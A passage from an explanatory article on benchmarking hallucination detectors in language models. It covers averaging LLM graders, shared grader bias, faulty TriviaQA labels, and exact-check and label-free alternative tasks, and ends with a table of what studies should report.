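Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged AUROC over several graders, varying the model, the prompt and the random sampling. The benefit of averaging levelled off after about ten rounds of grading. All the grading in their study cost about $40, so expense is not much of an obstacle.

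Like a majority vote, averaging doesn't remove errors that the graders share. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the hallucination rates from the seven graders averaged 20 percentage points too high with the faithfulness prompt. Adding more graders with that prompt would make the average more stable but no more accurate. With the factual-correctness prompt, the average rate was 6 points too low, mainly because of Llama-3-8B.

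Varying the prompt can also mix different criteria. One of the two prompts used by Ielanskyi and colleagues asks whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one, and the other asks whether it is correct, with the references as examples. If the proposed answer is "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing, the right response would be no to the first prompt and yes to the second. An average over both prompts therefore doesn't correspond to a clear definition of a hallucination.

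Using several graders is more clearly useful for finding faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their graders disagreed most, and found obvious problems in most of them. One question is what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged version of "wild cat". The answer to another should be a Canadian actor, but the accepted answers are all names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. A third consists only of the words "A Tale of Two Cities?"

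A person should still check each question before removing it, because some sound questions have answers that are hard to grade.

### Tasks that don't need a grader

Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest testing detectors on tasks where a program can check the answer. They used BigCodeBench, which runs tests on Python code, and COLLIE, whose tasks require text that meets exact constraints.

Graders did badly on COLLIE. Only the largest graders, with an adapted prompt, produced a ranking of detectors at all similar to the one from the exact check. A text can meet every constraint and still have nothing in common with the reference text, so comparing the two does little to show whether the text is correct.

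An exact check removes the grader's errors, but it changes what the benchmark measures. Code can fail a test, and a text can break a constraint, without making a false claim about the world. Good results on these tasks may therefore not carry over to questions about facts, and Ielanskyi and colleagues found that no detector was best on every task. Tests can also be incomplete and let faulty code pass.

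Two of their other proposals don't require anyone to judge the answer. One mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones and tests whether a detector gives the unanswerable ones higher scores. The other shuffles more and more of the words in a source passage and tests whether the detector's score rises. Both have reliable labels, but the labels describe the question or the passage, not the answer. A model can refuse an unanswerable question or still find the right answer in a shuffled passage. A detector would then lose points for correctly giving that response a low score.

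The shuffling test also ranked detectors differently from the other tasks. Adjusting for length helped on this test but hurt on almost all the other tasks. These tests are useful additions, but a benchmark for factual hallucinations still needs answers that someone has checked for false claims.

Ielanskyi and colleagues use Elo ratings to combine results across tasks, but these ratings don't correct the labels either. If faulty labels make the worse detector win on a dataset, that win still counts towards its rating.

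### What to report

Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating the criterion, writing it into the grader's prompt and validating the labels against a small human-labelled set. Readers also need enough detail to reproduce the labels, including the software used. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation of BLEU, another word-overlap score, returns zero if either text has fewer than four tokens. Many reference answers are that short, so even a perfect match would count as a hallucination.

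The second labeller should apply the same criterion but work differently, for example by using a grader from another company. Researchers should choose this labeller before they see any detector's results. If the two labellers rank the detectors differently, the paper should show both rankings, along with the ranking from the human-labelled sample.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Criterion | the definition of a hallucination; whether it covers every claim or only the core answer; how partial answers count |
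| Refusals | the rule, the number of refusals by each model, and the results without them |
| Labeller | the model version, full prompt and settings, or the formula and software package; the rule for unreadable replies |
| Threshold | the value, whether a score equal to it passes, and which answers the researchers used to choose it |
| Audit | the sampling plan and weights; kappa before the annotators settled disputes; both error rates with intervals, for all answers and for long ones; the tests for a shared bias |
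| Rankings | AUROC with intervals for every detector and the length baseline, using the main labeller, a second labeller and the human sample |
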